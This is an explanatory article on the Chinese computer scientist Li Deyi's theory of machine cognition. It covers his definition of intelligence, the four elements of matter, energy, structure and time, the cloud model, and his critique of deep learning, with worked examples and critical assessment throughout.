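# Li Deyi on machine cognition and the nature of intelligence

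## Who is Li Deyi, and what does he mean by intelligence?

Li Deyi (李德毅, born 1944) is a Chinese computer scientist, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and honorary president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI). His research has mainly been on uncertainty in artificial intelligence and on self-driving vehicles. In recent years he has also set out a general theory of thinking in people and machines, which he calls cognitive physics because it borrows the concepts and methods of physics. He holds that machines can think and learn, that human and machine cognition rest on the same four elements (matter, energy, structure and time), and that machines are not conscious and never will be. How these claims fit together depends on what he means by intelligence.

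### Career and lectures

Li received his doctorate in computer science in Edinburgh in 1983. The author note to his textbook on uncertainty, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, gives the university as Heriot-Watt, but Hangzhou Dianzi University's profile *李德毅* (2019) gives it as the University of Edinburgh. The author note is more likely to be right, since authors usually supply such notes themselves. Li first worked on databases. His VIAF library record, *Li, Deyi, 1944-*, lists a book on a database system in Prolog, a logic programming language, and Hangzhou Dianzi University credits him with proving that relational database schemas and predicate logic are equivalent. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999. He is also a major general and has headed the information science department of the National Natural Science Foundation. His recent Chinese papers list his affiliation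 as the Academy of Military Sciences, while an English paper from 2024 lists CAAI and Tsinghua University.

His best-known technical idea, the cloud model, relates words to numbers. Li (2015), in *脑认知的形式化* ("The Formalisation of Brain Cognition"), describes a concept by three quantities, called expectation, entropy and hyper-entropy. For "a safe following distance", the expectation is the most typical distance, the entropy is roughly how far acceptable distances spread around it, and the hyper-entropy is how much that spread itself varies. The model uses these quantities to generate individual values, or "cloud drops", which differ each time, much as drivers differ. His team's "driving brain" also imitates the uncertainty of human driving and has driven cars and buses on real roads, according to the World Robot Conference's speaker page *LI Deyi*.

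That page comes with a video, and Li reaches the public partly through conference talks of this kind and through interviews. In a 2016 interview with the Zhejiang news portal 浙江在线, *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*, he said that the next 15 to 20 years would be the age of AI. His journal essays also circulate outside the journals. On 15 September 2026 the portal Sina (新浪网) ran one as *李德毅院士：钟表不懂时间，AI没有意识* ("Clocks do not understand time, AI has no consciousness"), crediting an outlet called Turing Artificial Intelligence, which had taken the text from *CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems*. For English readers, Xuwen Liu's *Machine Intelligence and Humanity Benefit From “Spiral” of Mutual Learning* summarises Li's 2023 paper on cognitive physics. Dated transcripts of his lectures are scarce, so his papers and essays are the firmest record of what he argues in them.

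### One definition for people and machines

Li (2024), in *论智能的困扰和释放* ("On the Puzzle and Release of Intelligence"), starts from the problem that researchers in artificial intelligence have no agreed definition of intelligence. Pei Wang makes the same complaint in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* and adds that the working definitions in use are not equivalent and are sometimes incompatible. Li proposes a definition of 33 Chinese characters, which he considers plain enough that its terms need no further definition. He has also defined intelligence more briefly as the ability to learn, together with the ability to explain and solve problems.

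Li, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *The Four Most Basic Elements In Machine Cognition*, expand on this by dividing problems into preset and real-world ones. Preset problems, like those in school textbooks, are ones that someone has adapted from real life, stated formally and shown to have solutions. Real-world problems are not guaranteed to have solutions. They define learning as the ability to explain and solve preset problems, usually with outside help, and its purpose is to prepare the learner for real-world ones. A student who can solve only textbook exercises has therefore learned something, but has shown only half of what Li means by intelligence.

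Li and colleagues say the definition includes explaining as well as solving because each makes the other easier. By 2026 Li had adjusted the wording. *智创未来，未来已来* (2026) ("Intelligence Creates the Future, and the Future Is Here") refers to explaining phenomena and solving problems, which is clearer because phenomena call for explanation. He applies the formula both to human intelligence and to what he calls the core of cognition, so he evidently treats the two terms as close in meaning. A definition that needs no further defining should settle whether intelligence requires both abilities or just one, and this wording doesn't. A chess program, for example, may find winning moves without being able to explain them. If intelligence requires both abilities, the program lacks it, but if either is enough, a good deal of ordinary software qualifies.

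Li wants a single definition for people and machines because he thinks the usual practice is unfair to machines. He writes that ever since the Dartmouth meeting of the 1950s gave the field its name, people have reacted to it with anger or anxiety, defended the traditional boundaries of cognition and insisted that what machines have is not "real" intelligence. He attributes this to nostalgia for a time when only humans had intelligence. In response, he points to the history of π. In about the year 500, the mathematician Zu Chongzhi showed that π lies between 3.1415926 and 3.1415927 by working up to a polygon with 12,288 sides. Around 1950, the electronic computer ENIAC calculated π to 2,037 decimal places. Li remarks that nobody has doubted that the brain and the machine were computing the same number, or that both got it right. The example works because the standard of correctness is the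 same whoever does the calculation. But it is about as favourable an example as he could have picked, since many of the real-world problems in his own definition, such as how to bring up a child, have no answer that everybody can check.

Li's second argument is based on writing. He thinks humans differ from other animals because they found a way to put their thoughts outside their bodies, on bamboo, bronze and paper, where the thoughts outlast the thinker. He argues that the mechanisation of mathematics did the same for intelligence. The parallel is suggestive but looser than he makes it. A book preserves a proof, but somebody still has to read it, whereas Li thinks machines also carry out the thinking. The history of writing doesn't support that stronger claim.

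### Intelligence without feeling

The second purpose of the definition is to separate intelligence from consciousness, desire and emotion. Li complains that people have kept them entangled. Li and colleagues describe a person's inner life as a mixture of consciousness, desire, emotion, belief and intelligence, and they attribute people's differing values to differing mixtures. In their view, intelligence is the ingredient that people can extract and place in a machine. This appeals to engineers because they don't have to solve the problem of consciousness before building something intelligent.

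Li supports separating intelligence from consciousness and emotion with a brief account of how the brain evolved. In his account, the brainstem, which regulates the body, has consciousness; emotion developed gradually with the mammals; and the cortex then expanded rapidly on top of both. If that order is right, the three are at least distinguishable. But the same account supports his opponents about equally well, because in the one species whose intelligence he describes at any length, intelligence developed on a base of consciousness and emotion and has never appeared without them.

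Other Chinese researchers understand intelligence differently. Lin Zuoquan (2025), in *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"), argues that because human intelligent activity includes consciousness, an AI with intelligence comparable to ours should presumably have comparable machine consciousness too. Li Yujian (2024), in *认知相对论* ("Theory of Cognitive Relativity"), holds that the core question for strong AI is whether a system is conscious, however powerful its functions may be. Li Deyi uses almost the same phrase, "strong intelligence", for performance beyond the human level in one or several fields, so the two could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was strong. Liu Wei, in *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on Intelligence"), makes a more basic objection, that intelligence is not a separate ingredient that can be extracted. He defines it as an adaptive ability that emerges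 when people, machines and their environment interact, and he regards it as a fusion of fact and value.

Li's choice is useful mainly because it turns "is this machine intelligent?" into a question that people can investigate. They can give the machine problems with known answers and see whether it improves, then give it unsolved problems and see what it does with them, without having to look inside it for a feeling. But Li has settled by stipulation that intelligence can exist without feeling, because he has left feeling out of the meaning of the word. Lin need not change his mind in response, since he and Li are using the word differently.

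Whichever definition of intelligence we use, we can still try to find out whether there are real-world problems that only a creature with feelings can solve. Examples might include consoling a bereaved friend or deciding which of two aims matters more. If such problems exist, an unfeeling machine would fall short of human intelligence on them, even by Li's own definition. Leaving consciousness out of the definition is also no evidence that machines lack it, so Li's denial of machine consciousness needs separate arguments.

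### Two spaces and four kinds of intelligence

Li and colleagues place human life in two spaces. Physical space is the outer world of stars, rivers, tables and other people, where people perceive and act. Cognitive space is the inner world, where they think and can imagine things that do not exist. Cognition is a loop through both spaces, from perception to thought to action, and the results of the action feed back into perception. Each time around the loop, the thinker makes progress on four questions: where, what, why and how.

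Li assigns two kinds of intelligence to each space. Perceptual and behavioural intelligence belong to physical space and together make up embodied intelligence, the kind a body shows when it deals with its surroundings. Computational and memory intelligence belong to cognitive space.

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 50 kilometres an hour when somebody steps off the kerb ahead. The car's sensors register where the object is and which way it is moving at a given moment (spatiotemporal recognition), and its software classifies the object as a pedestrian (pattern recognition). Together these make up perceptual intelligence. Memory supplies what the car has stored about this road and about what people do when they step off kerbs. Computation works out where the pedestrian will be in the next second or two, and whether braking will be enough. Behavioural intelligence is the braking or swerving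 itself. The pedestrian may then stop or start to run, and the sensors detect this and the loop begins again.

Li ranks memory before computation and says that memory restricts computation. The example suggests why. The pedestrian could do countless things but has very little time, and stored experience narrows the options to the few worth calculating.

The four kinds overlap, though. To recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, the car's software runs a large calculation over patterns it retained from training, so perceptual intelligence involves both computation and memory. The same is true when a person recognises a face. It seems best to read the four kinds as jobs that any intelligent system must do, without expecting a separate part for each.

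The idea of cognitive space raises a harder difficulty. Li and colleagues introduce this space as subjective and associate it with consciousness, desire, emotion and belief. Later they write that individuals "or machines" form their cognition partly in a subjective, internal cognitive space. If machines have no consciousness, it is unclear whose subjective space this is. The charitable reading is that the term refers to wherever a system stores and transforms symbols, and that in humans it also includes an inner life. Without something like this reading, Li would contradict himself about whether machines have an inner life.

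### The Turing test, and what Li left open

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Many people have since taken the Turing test as a behavioural definition of intelligence. Deng Ketao and Zhang Guihong, in *机器智能何以可能* ("The Possibility of Machine Intelligence"), call this a misunderstanding. They say Turing always believed that machine intelligence was possible, but never claimed that passing the test would make a machine intelligent.

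Li and colleagues think that the wide use of ChatGPT has "normalized" the Turing test in its conversational form, and Li repeated in 2026 that machine-generated language had made it routine. He cites Turing's own paper for this, not a trial with judges, so the claim is better read as a remark about daily life than as an experimental result. Like the test, Li's definition replaces a question about inner life with one about performance. But the test covers only conversation, and a machine passes if it can be mistaken for a human. A machine could meet Li's definition while being quite unlike a person, and a machine that only talked would show little of what he calls perceptual and behavioural intelligence. He therefore wants a further test that involves a body.

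Li has not always sounded so sure that intelligence is separate from feeling. In an undated journal foreword, *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten Questions on New-Generation Artificial Intelligence"), he presented the short form of his definition as a basic consensus, then listed questions he thought still needed discussion. He first asked how consciousness, emotion, wisdom and intelligence are related, and whether intelligence contains consciousness and emotion, consciousness contains intelligence, or they are merely associated. The shorter definition suggests that the foreword came before the 2024 paper. If so, Li has since answered the question largely through how he defines intelligence.

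Li's fourth question is whether robots, which he writes will not have human emotions and desires, will still have a motive to learn or any goals in learning. This question is more awkward for him because learning is half of his definition. Li and colleagues say that the search for truth, knowledge and beauty is a natural human desire and a product of evolution, yet they expect machines to achieve "self-driven growth" in cognition. Today engineers set the goals when they train a machine, which is enough for it to learn to solve preset problems. It is much less clear what would drive a machine with no desires to look for problems of its own.

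## What does Li think cognition is made of?

Li arrives at his four elements of cognition (matter, energy, structure and time) through the history of technology. He and his colleagues argue that tools require matter and structure, powered machines also require energy, and machines that can think require all three plus time. Li treats human and machine cognition as one subject mainly because he believes human thought needs the same four elements.

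### From the wheel to the computer

The Sumerians had wheels by about 3200 BC. Li and colleagues picture a craftsman cutting a slice from a tree trunk and rounding it. The wood is the matter, and its flat, round shape is the structure. The craftsman could leave energy out of the design because a person or an animal would do the pulling.

In a pendulum clock, energy is part of the design. A falling weight keeps the pendulum swinging, and gears turn the swings into a steady movement of the hands. Li adds in *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines* that time still contributes nothing to how the clock works. The hands display the time, but the displayed time has no effect on the pendulum.

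A computer also has a clock, usually a vibrating quartz crystal, but its ticks control the rest of the machine. At each tick the processor moves to its next step, which can use the results of earlier steps. Li thinks this makes time a working element of the machine and makes machine thought possible.

The boundary between clocks and computers is less sharp than Li suggests. A striking clock keeps count of the hours and rings the right number of strokes, and the Jacquard loom of 1804 wove patterns by following a chain of punched cards. Both use a sequence to determine their next step, and neither thinks. Li has also drawn the line in different places. In his January 2026 essay, he groups clocks and steam engines with computers as inventions that embed structure in matter, energy and time. A computer probably differs from clocks and looms in having a large memory whose contents can change its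 next step.

Li fits these inventions into a history of three "cognitive revolutions". Writing and education brought the first, about 5,000 years ago, by letting people inherit knowledge without relying on their genes. The growth of science and technology over the past 500 years was the second, and AI is now bringing the third.

### Why he calls structure and time "virtual"

Li describes the four elements as "two virtual, two real". Matter and energy exist in the physical world. He says structure and time are abstractions that thinkers use to keep track of how matter is arranged and how it changes.

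He thinks these abstractions depend on memory. Someone watching a ball roll across a table can notice that it has moved only if they remember where it was. Without memory, Li writes, people would live permanently in the present and have no concept of time. He also points out that since 1967 physicists have defined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in the caesium atom. He reasons that if even the unit of time refers to an atom, there is no time apart from matter and energy.

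The argument about memory plausibly explains how people acquire the concept of time, but it doesn't show that time is only a concept. Caesium atoms oscillated at the same frequency for billions of years before any creature could remember anything, and the 1967 definition of the second specifies how to measure time, not whether it is real. It is also hard to see how energy could be more real than time, because the unit of energy, the joule, is defined using the second (a joule is a kilogram metre squared per second squared).

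Li's account of structure has a similar problem, because he uses one word both for the roundness of a wheel and for the idea of roundness in somebody's head. Diamond and graphite are both carbon but differ in how their atoms are arranged, and diamond scratches glass whether or not anyone has formed an idea of that arrangement. Most of Li's account still holds if we separate structure from the idea of it. Arrangement and change then belong to the world, and a thinker with a memory can form ideas of them.

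### Hard and soft structures

Li also distinguishes hard structures, which are arrangements of matter and energy, from soft structures, which are symbols, concepts, programs or pieces of knowledge. Li calls soft structures "parasitic" because they always need a carrier.

In a self-driving car, the hard structures include the chassis, motor, sensors and chips. The soft structures include the driving program, the map and the traffic rules. An engineer can copy the map into a thousand cars, but somebody has to build each car separately. One soft structure can also depend on another, as the driving program depends on the operating system.

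The letter A shows how a soft structure forms. People print and write it in many shapes, and each patch of ink on paper is a hard structure. A reader groups these shapes and abstracts from them the single letter "A", which is a soft structure. Philosophers call this the distinction between a type and its tokens. Li and colleagues say that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, does something similar when it learns to recognise the letter in many people's handwriting.

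Li places a soft structure, such as the letter A, in the pattern of connections across a network of neurons rather than in a single brain cell. Learning strengthens some of these connections and weakens others, so a person's thoughts gradually change their brain. According to Li and colleagues, machines differ because their hard structures cannot grow, repair themselves or reproduce, although their soft structures can copy themselves freely.

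The distinction helps explain why the same program can run on different chips, or why a violin and a piano can play the same score (Li's own example). But Li also says that soft structures are non-material and have no objective existence, which is hard to reconcile with how the car behaves. If a new speed limit in the stored map makes the car slow down, something about the map has had a physical effect. The simplest explanation is that the map is a pattern of electrical charges in the car's memory, which is as objective as the roundness of a wheel.

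Li also uses soft structures to argue that information is not fundamental. In a 2024 article on the foundations of cognitive physics, he says that information is neither matter nor energy but derives from structure and time. He therefore leaves it off his list of elements, and he rejects the popular description of the information revolution as a fourth industrial revolution.

### Energy, clocks and order

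To explain how the four elements produce thinking, Li proposes a chain in which energy drives a clock, the clock produces a sequence, the sequence supports recursion, and recursion keeps the machine ordered. In *Physics in the 21st Century*, Li (2026) calls the clock, the sequence and recursion the keys to activating a machine.

Recursion means solving a task by breaking it into smaller tasks until each is simple enough to do directly. A self-driving car breaks "overtake the lorry" into "move right, speed up, move back", then turns each of these into steering and throttle values, which its processor computes through millions of elementary instructions. Li distinguishes this from iteration, in which the result of one round becomes the starting point of the next, as when a child builds on last year's arithmetic.

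The link from recursion to order is the least obvious one. Left alone, physical systems tend towards disorder, which physicists measure as entropy. In *What Is Life?*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that living things hold off decay by drawing order, or "negative entropy", from their surroundings. Li extends the idea to machines and writes that they "live" on negative entropy. One sensible physical reading is that voltages in a chip drift and pick up noise, and the circuits keep pushing them back to a clean 0 or 1, using electricity and giving off heat. The process stops if the power fails. Li and colleagues note that the machine can start again when the power returns, whereas a brain deprived of energy for long cannot.

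Li takes the idea of negative feedback from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. If a self-driving car drifts 20 centimetres to the left of its lane's centre, its sensors measure the error, the controller steers right, and the correction shrinks as the error does. In Liu's summary, Li describes control as the use of negative feedback to reduce entropy and keep a machine's behaviour stable. Li also claims that any reward or punishment function is equivalent to a feedback system that drives a deviation to zero. This claim is too strong, because a program that earns more reward for every extra point in a game has no target score to settle at.

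Alan Turing's contribution is the theory of computation. In 1936 he showed that a simple device following a finite set of rules could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a procedure. For Li, this shows how much a machine can do by reusing a few soft structures.

The chain explains less than Li hopes, because many ordered systems export entropy without thinking. Svozil (2023), writing about cognition and physics, places Schrödinger's work beside that of Ilya Prigogine and Gregoire Nicolis on self-organisation in systems away from equilibrium. One such system is a hurricane, which keeps its shape as long as warm water supplies it with energy. The amount of entropy a system exports is also a poor guide to whether it thinks. A processor that draws 300 watts and releases the heat into a room at 300 kelvin (27°C) adds one joule per kelvin of entropy to the room every second,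 the same as a 300-watt electric heater.

The clock is also a weak link in Li's chain. In the 1990s Steve Furber's group at Manchester built the AMULET processors, which ran ordinary programs without a central clock. Instead, their parts signalled to one another when they had finished a step. Brains don't appear to have a master clock either. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, interviewed in The Transmitter's *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics*, studies how brains tell time through the changing activity of circuits in the cortex. His work supports Li's view that timing matters to cognition, but it suggests that timing can arise within the circuits themselves. Li could meet this objection by replying that he needs only sequence, whatever produces it, but he would then have to drop the clock from his chain.

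### Joining three schools of AI

Li wants his theory to unite three traditions in AI research. He takes abstraction from the symbolic school, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules; association from the connectionist school, which builds neural networks; and interaction from the behaviourist school, which studies how machines act in their surroundings.

A child learning about chairs needs all three. She abstracts "chair" from many different objects, associates it with a tree stump because both are good to sit on, and then sits on the stump and finds out whether it wobbles. The result feeds back into what she knows. Li calls this repeated process a cognitive spiral.

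Li uses the combination of abstraction, association and interaction to criticise Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who proposed in 1976 that a physical system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Li and colleagues reply that the proposal omits association and interaction, and that large language models have succeeded without strict logical relations between their parts. The models' success is good evidence against the need for hand-written rules. But it also blurs Li's division, because a neural network that learns the letter A from examples forms an abstraction by association. The three terms are better read as abilities a thinker needs than as components an engineer could take from three separate kinds of program.

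### Brute-force thinking

In Li's account, people and machines share the same elements, but machines outdo people at some tasks through brute-force thinking. Machines are very fast and can copy and recombine soft structures almost without limit, so they can search through possibilities no person would have time to try.

His favourite evidence is again the history of π, which he traces to a Babylonian tablet of about 1900 BC that gives 25/8, or 3.125. Around 200 BC Archimedes used 96-sided polygons to place π between 3.140845 and 3.1428571. By Li's count, it took 1,700 years to gain one decimal place and another 800 to gain four more, which brings the history up to Zu Chongzhi. After ENIAC came the NORC computer, which calculated 3,089 places in 13 minutes in 1954. An IBM supercomputer reached 1.01 billion in 1989, and by 2011 the record had passed a trillion. Li and colleagues estimate that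 a trillion digits would fill a pile of paper 100,000 metres high.

Machines did calculate pi faster, but Li's timeline jumps from about the year 500 to 1950. In between, mathematicians replaced polygons with infinite series, which need far less work for each digit. By 1873, William Shanks had calculated 527 correct decimals by hand. ENIAC used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706. Machine speed therefore accounts for only part of the progress, and better methods that people found account for much of the rest.

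Li's other illustration is a whole human life, which he puts at about 3 billion seconds, or 95 years. He says that a human thinking cycle lasts from a fraction of a second down to a millisecond, while a machine's can be as short as a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. He concludes that a machine could replay a century of human thought in a few seconds.

At one step per millisecond, 3 billion seconds contain 3 trillion steps. A machine taking a picosecond per step would need 3 seconds, as Li says. However, each cycle of a 5 GHz processor lasts 200 picoseconds, so 3 trillion cycles take 10 minutes. The answer also depends heavily on what we count as a step. If a human step lasts a tenth of a second, the same processor needs only 6 seconds.

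A more serious problem is that one clock cycle does much less than one thought. In one cycle a processor core might add a few numbers, and recognising a face takes an enormous number of such operations. Brains also work in parallel. Li estimates that the brain has nearly 100 billion nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or roughly 100 trillion connections in total. If each cell fires once a second on average, a lifetime contains about 3 × 10²³ signals across connections, and a single 5 GHz core handling one per cycle would need almost 2 million years to replay them. This comparison may overstate the time a machine would need, since nobody knows how many of those signals matter to a thought, and modern chips do many operations at once. Still, the gap between 3 seconds and 2 million years shows that the calculation establishes little.

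Engineers do not treat clock speed as thinking speed. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes a chip that runs a neural dynamical system, a network combined with equations for how a system changes, in under 10 milliseconds. If a clock cycle were a thought, ordinary chips would have passed the brain decades ago. Speed is also not the only measure. Ganguli (2026) writes that human intelligence is still several orders of magnitude ahead of AI, especially in data and energy efficiency. Li's comparison of lifetimes leaves out energy, although it is one of his four elements.

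Li's more modest conclusion, that we shouldn't look down on machines for lacking feelings or on people for thinking slowly, is easier to accept. It is his reading of Turing's remark that we shouldn't blame a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Li also hopes that machines' speed will stimulate human imagination.

### The cloud model

The cloud model, the most mathematical part of cognitive physics, is much older than the four-element theory. *A Survey on Cloud Model* (Sun, Zhang and Qiu, 2023) dates it to 1995. Li designed it to improve on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In a fuzzy set, an object can belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. A temperature of 28°C might count as "pleasantly warm" to degree 0.6. Li objected that once somebody has chosen the formula for calculating the degree of membership,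 the result is always exactly 0.6, although people don't use words that precisely. In the cloud model, the degree of membership varies at random.

Li (2000), in *Uncertainty in Knowledge Representation*, labels the model's three quantities Ex (expectation, the typical value), En (entropy, the spread) and He (hyper-entropy, the variation in that spread). In the usual version, which Xu also sets out, a computer generates one "cloud drop" by making two random draws from normal distributions (bell curves). It first draws a spread, En', from N(En, He²), a bell curve centred on En with standard deviation He. It then draws a value, x, from N(Ex, En'²). The degree to which x belongs to the concept is

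μ(x) = exp(−(x − Ex)² / (2En'²)).

The concept "pleasantly warm" might have Ex = 25, En = 3 and He = 0.3, all in degrees Celsius. Suppose the first draw gives En' = 3.2 and the second gives x = 28. The value lies 3 degrees from the expectation, so the exponent is −9 / 20.48, or about −0.44, and the membership is about 0.64. If we keep x at 28 and draw En' again, the membership changes. About 95 per cent of the time, En' falls between 2.4 and 3.6, which puts the membership of 28 degrees between about 0.46 and 0.71. When He is zero, this variation disappears and the model gives an ordinary fuzzy set.

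Because each value comes from a bell curve whose width varies, the drops as a whole don't follow a normal distribution. *Stationary Solution of p-Order Cloud Model via Stochastic Recurrence Equation* (2025) notes that their probability density has a sharp peak, heavy tails, and no analytical solution. Researchers can approximate the distribution by generating many drops.

The "entropy" En is the width of a bell curve, measured in degrees in this example. Unlike the entropy in Schrödinger's argument, it has nothing to do with heat or decay. A wider curve has more entropy in the sense used in information theory, but that number is not equal to En. Li's use of the same vocabulary in the cloud model and in his physics makes the two look more closely related than they are.

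Engineers have found the model useful. Sun and colleagues describe a controller that balanced one, two and three linked pendulums upright with a single motor, and others have applied the model to faults in power transformers and to coastal erosion. *Efficient and Trustworthy Block Propagation for Blockchain-enabled Mobile Embodied AI Networks* (2025) applies it to blockchain networks. *Multicriteria Group Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Using Interval Data and Cloud Models* (2020) compares it with one of its competitors, type-2 fuzzy sets, an approach that puts upper and lower limits on a membership function and analyses the uncertainty without random drops.

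The model formalises how a vague word applies to a measurable quantity, with some variation from one occasion to the next. It assumes that the best examples of a concept are also the most common. This holds for "about 20 years old" but not for "tall", since the clearest examples of tall people are rare. Words like that would need a cloud with a different basic shape. The model also leaves out most of what we normally mean by thinking. Somebody has to decide that temperature is the relevant quantity, and the formula for "warm" doesn't explain how a person gets from "it's warm" to "let's eat outside".

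Within those limits, the model makes testable predictions. In the example, everyone should agree that 25 degrees is pleasantly warm, because the formula gives exactly 1 there whatever the value of En'. People should disagree most at about 4 degrees above or below it. Such complete agreement about the ideal temperature would be surprising, and a better model might let Ex vary too.

### Can anyone test the four-element theory?

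It is much harder to say what would count against the four-element theory, and nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of it. In December 2024 Tsinghua University held a workshop on cognitive physics, where 12 members of China's national academies spoke to an audience of more than 120. Li encouraged Chinese researchers to dare to criticise and to accept feedback, but Tsinghua's bulletin reports praise for his work and no objections.

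Someone could refute the claim that cognition needs matter, energy, structure and time only by finding a thinker that lacked one of them. No scientist expects to find a mind without matter or energy, and a thought without arrangement or change would be hard even to describe. The theory does imply that a language model's stored parameters aren't thinking while the computer is off, but hardly anyone believes they are. The four elements also don't distinguish thinkers from other things, since a microwave oven's controller has all four, along with a clock, a sequence of steps and a program that repeats.

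Li's claim that human and machine intelligence have the same mathematical structure and operational sequence is bolder, and it could turn out to be false. To test it, researchers would need to specify the structure in advance, then look for it in recordings from people's brains and in the workings of a machine doing the same task. They would also need to look for it in an ordinary appliance such as a microwave oven, because if it turned up there too, we would learn little about cognition from it.

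## What does Li say current AI lacks?

In Li's view, people and machines think with the same four elements, but machines still do some things badly because researchers have put too much effort into computation and too little into memory and interaction with the physical world. In his January 2026 essay, he traces both faults to the Turing machine and urges researchers to move beyond it.

### Two complaints about the Turing machine

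The machine Turing described in 1936 has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what the head does next. Li complains that this model deals with computation and thinking but not with memory or the machine's surroundings.

The first complaint is wrong if taken literally, because the tape is an unlimited memory. Li seems to mean that the tape only stores things. A symbol stays unchanged until the head overwrites it, whereas people condense and reshape what they remember. In 2015 Li made a narrower complaint about the standard von Neumann computer design, which separates the processor from the memory. He argued that the brain's units remember, calculate and interact at once, and that machines built the same way would use much less energy. Some chip designers agree. In *类脑计算* ("Brain-Inspired Computing"), a set of slides from August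 2026, the Shanghai company 循忆星海 estimates that moving data around a chip takes more than 100 times as much time and power as the calculations do. The company has an interest in the comparison because it develops chips that combine memory and calculation.

The second complaint is fair as a description. A Turing machine starts with its input on the tape and runs without further input, while a car's surroundings change all the time. But an ordinary computer can read a sensor between steps, and Li's own self-driving car did this. *A Hardware Platform Framework for an Intelligent Vehicle* (Li and Gao, 2018) describes a vehicle controlled by an industrial PC with an Intel i7 processor. "Going beyond the Turing machine" is therefore advice about how to organise a program and what to connect it to, and doesn't require a new kind of computing.

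### Why memory comes first

Li and colleagues write that memory comes before computation and restricts it. In mental arithmetic, for example, most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56. They have to calculate 17 × 24, but they do it by remembering smaller products and keeping the intermediate results in mind, and they fail if there are too many to keep.

Memory doesn't always come before computation. Somebody had to work out 7 × 8 before anyone could memorise it, and recalling the answer takes some processing too. In 2015 Li wrote that memory and computation always happen together, which is easier to defend than his later ranking of memory first.

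Li divides memory into three kinds. Immediate memory holds a rich but very brief record of what the senses have just picked up. Working memory holds what matters to the present task, and long-term memory keeps selected traces for later. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws the same comparison between people and AI systems. It also says that an AI system can keep long-term memories either in the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or in an outside store such as a database.

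Forgetting belongs to intelligence, in Li's view, because a brain that kept everything would be overloaded, and because deciding what to keep involves simplifying and abstracting. He describes what remains in memory as the convolution of a cognition function and a forgetting function, without specifying either. A convolution adds up past experiences, each reduced by the time that has passed since:

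M(t) = Σ c(s) · f(t − s),

where c(s) is how strongly an experience registered at time s, and f is the fraction that survives after a given delay. Suppose half of a memory fades each week. A driver who took a route once, three weeks ago, has 1/8 of the memory left. If she also took it two weeks ago and one week ago, she has 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2, or 7/8. This fits Li's remark that repeated memories are harder to lose. With this choice of f, however, both memories go on halving every week, although in people well-spaced practice usually slows forgetting down. The formula also has no term for whether the route will ever be useful again.

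Others have reached similar conclusions about forgetting. The philosopher Ali Boyle, in LSE's *Why AI must learn to forget* (2022), argues that a machine that never forgot would be inefficient and socially dangerous. *Rethinking Memory in AI* lists forgetting among six basic memory operations, alongside consolidation and retrieval. The question isn't settled for brains. At a Columbia event described in the Zuckerman Institute's *Symposium on Memory, Neuroscience and AI Sparks Questions and Debate*, neuroscientists took opposing sides on whether forgetting is useful.

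Li admires the brain's ability to forget selectively. Neural networks are prone to nearly the opposite, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Machine Memory Intelligence* (2025) that training on a new task can alter all of a model's parameters, including those that an earlier task depended on. A model that has learned German road signs might get worse at recognizing them after it is trained on Spanish ones.

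### His list of deep learning's limits

Li's 2024 paper lists seven limits of deep learning. He submitted it in June 2023, and some of the list has aged quickly.

Li wrote that training seldom combined vision, language and bodily action. This criticism no longer holds for perception, because multimodal models handle text, images and sound together. In *具身智能自主无人系统技术* ("Embodied Intelligence Autonomous Unmanned Systems Technology", 2025), Sun Changyin and colleagues treat perception driven by such models as a key technology for unmanned vehicles and robots. Progress in combining perception with action is slower.

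Li also complained about the cost of labels. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, which nobody has to label, and this was already true in 2023. His complaint still applies to robots, which need expensive data. Hao Jianye, Tang Hongyao and Zheng Yan name the difficulty of collecting good data as one of their field's main obstacles in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* (2026) ("Key Challenges and Techniques of Embodied Intelligence").

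Li also objected that training examples are taken from other people's viewpoints and presented in no particular order, when a machine should gather its own. Developers have partly met this objection. Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli's *圣杯战争* (2024) ("The Grail Quest") describes game-playing agents, such as DeepMind's SIMA, that work from the image on the screen and act through a keyboard and mouse. But according to *面向物理属性的机器人认知学习* (2025) ("Robot Cognitive Learning by Considering Physical Properties"), by Sun Fuchun and colleagues, most research still models a robot as a fixed, one-way mapping from observation to action.

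His claim that deep learning has no selective attention is puzzling, because attention is the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Take the sentence "The lorry couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too low." To process "it", a transformer scores how relevant each other word is and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

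weight of word i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all the words.

If the only words were "bridge", "lorry" and "pass", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network would draw mostly on "bridge". Researchers were also using attention for self-driving cars by then, as in IEEE Brain's *Brain-inspired cognitive model with attention for self-driving cars*.

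Li probably had a different mechanism in mind, since he says the missing one should interpret new observations using the current task and long-term memory. A driver who wants to turn left, for example, looks for oncoming traffic and remembers that the junction has a cycle lane. A transformer only weighs what is already in its input, so something else has to point the camera or retrieve the memory. Li's complaint was wrong as he worded it, but AI agents that search stored notes before acting now do part of what he seems to have meant.

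The complaint about robustness has also held up in part, since attackers can still mislead models with specially prepared images or text. But deep learning is much more general than Li suggested, as a single model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

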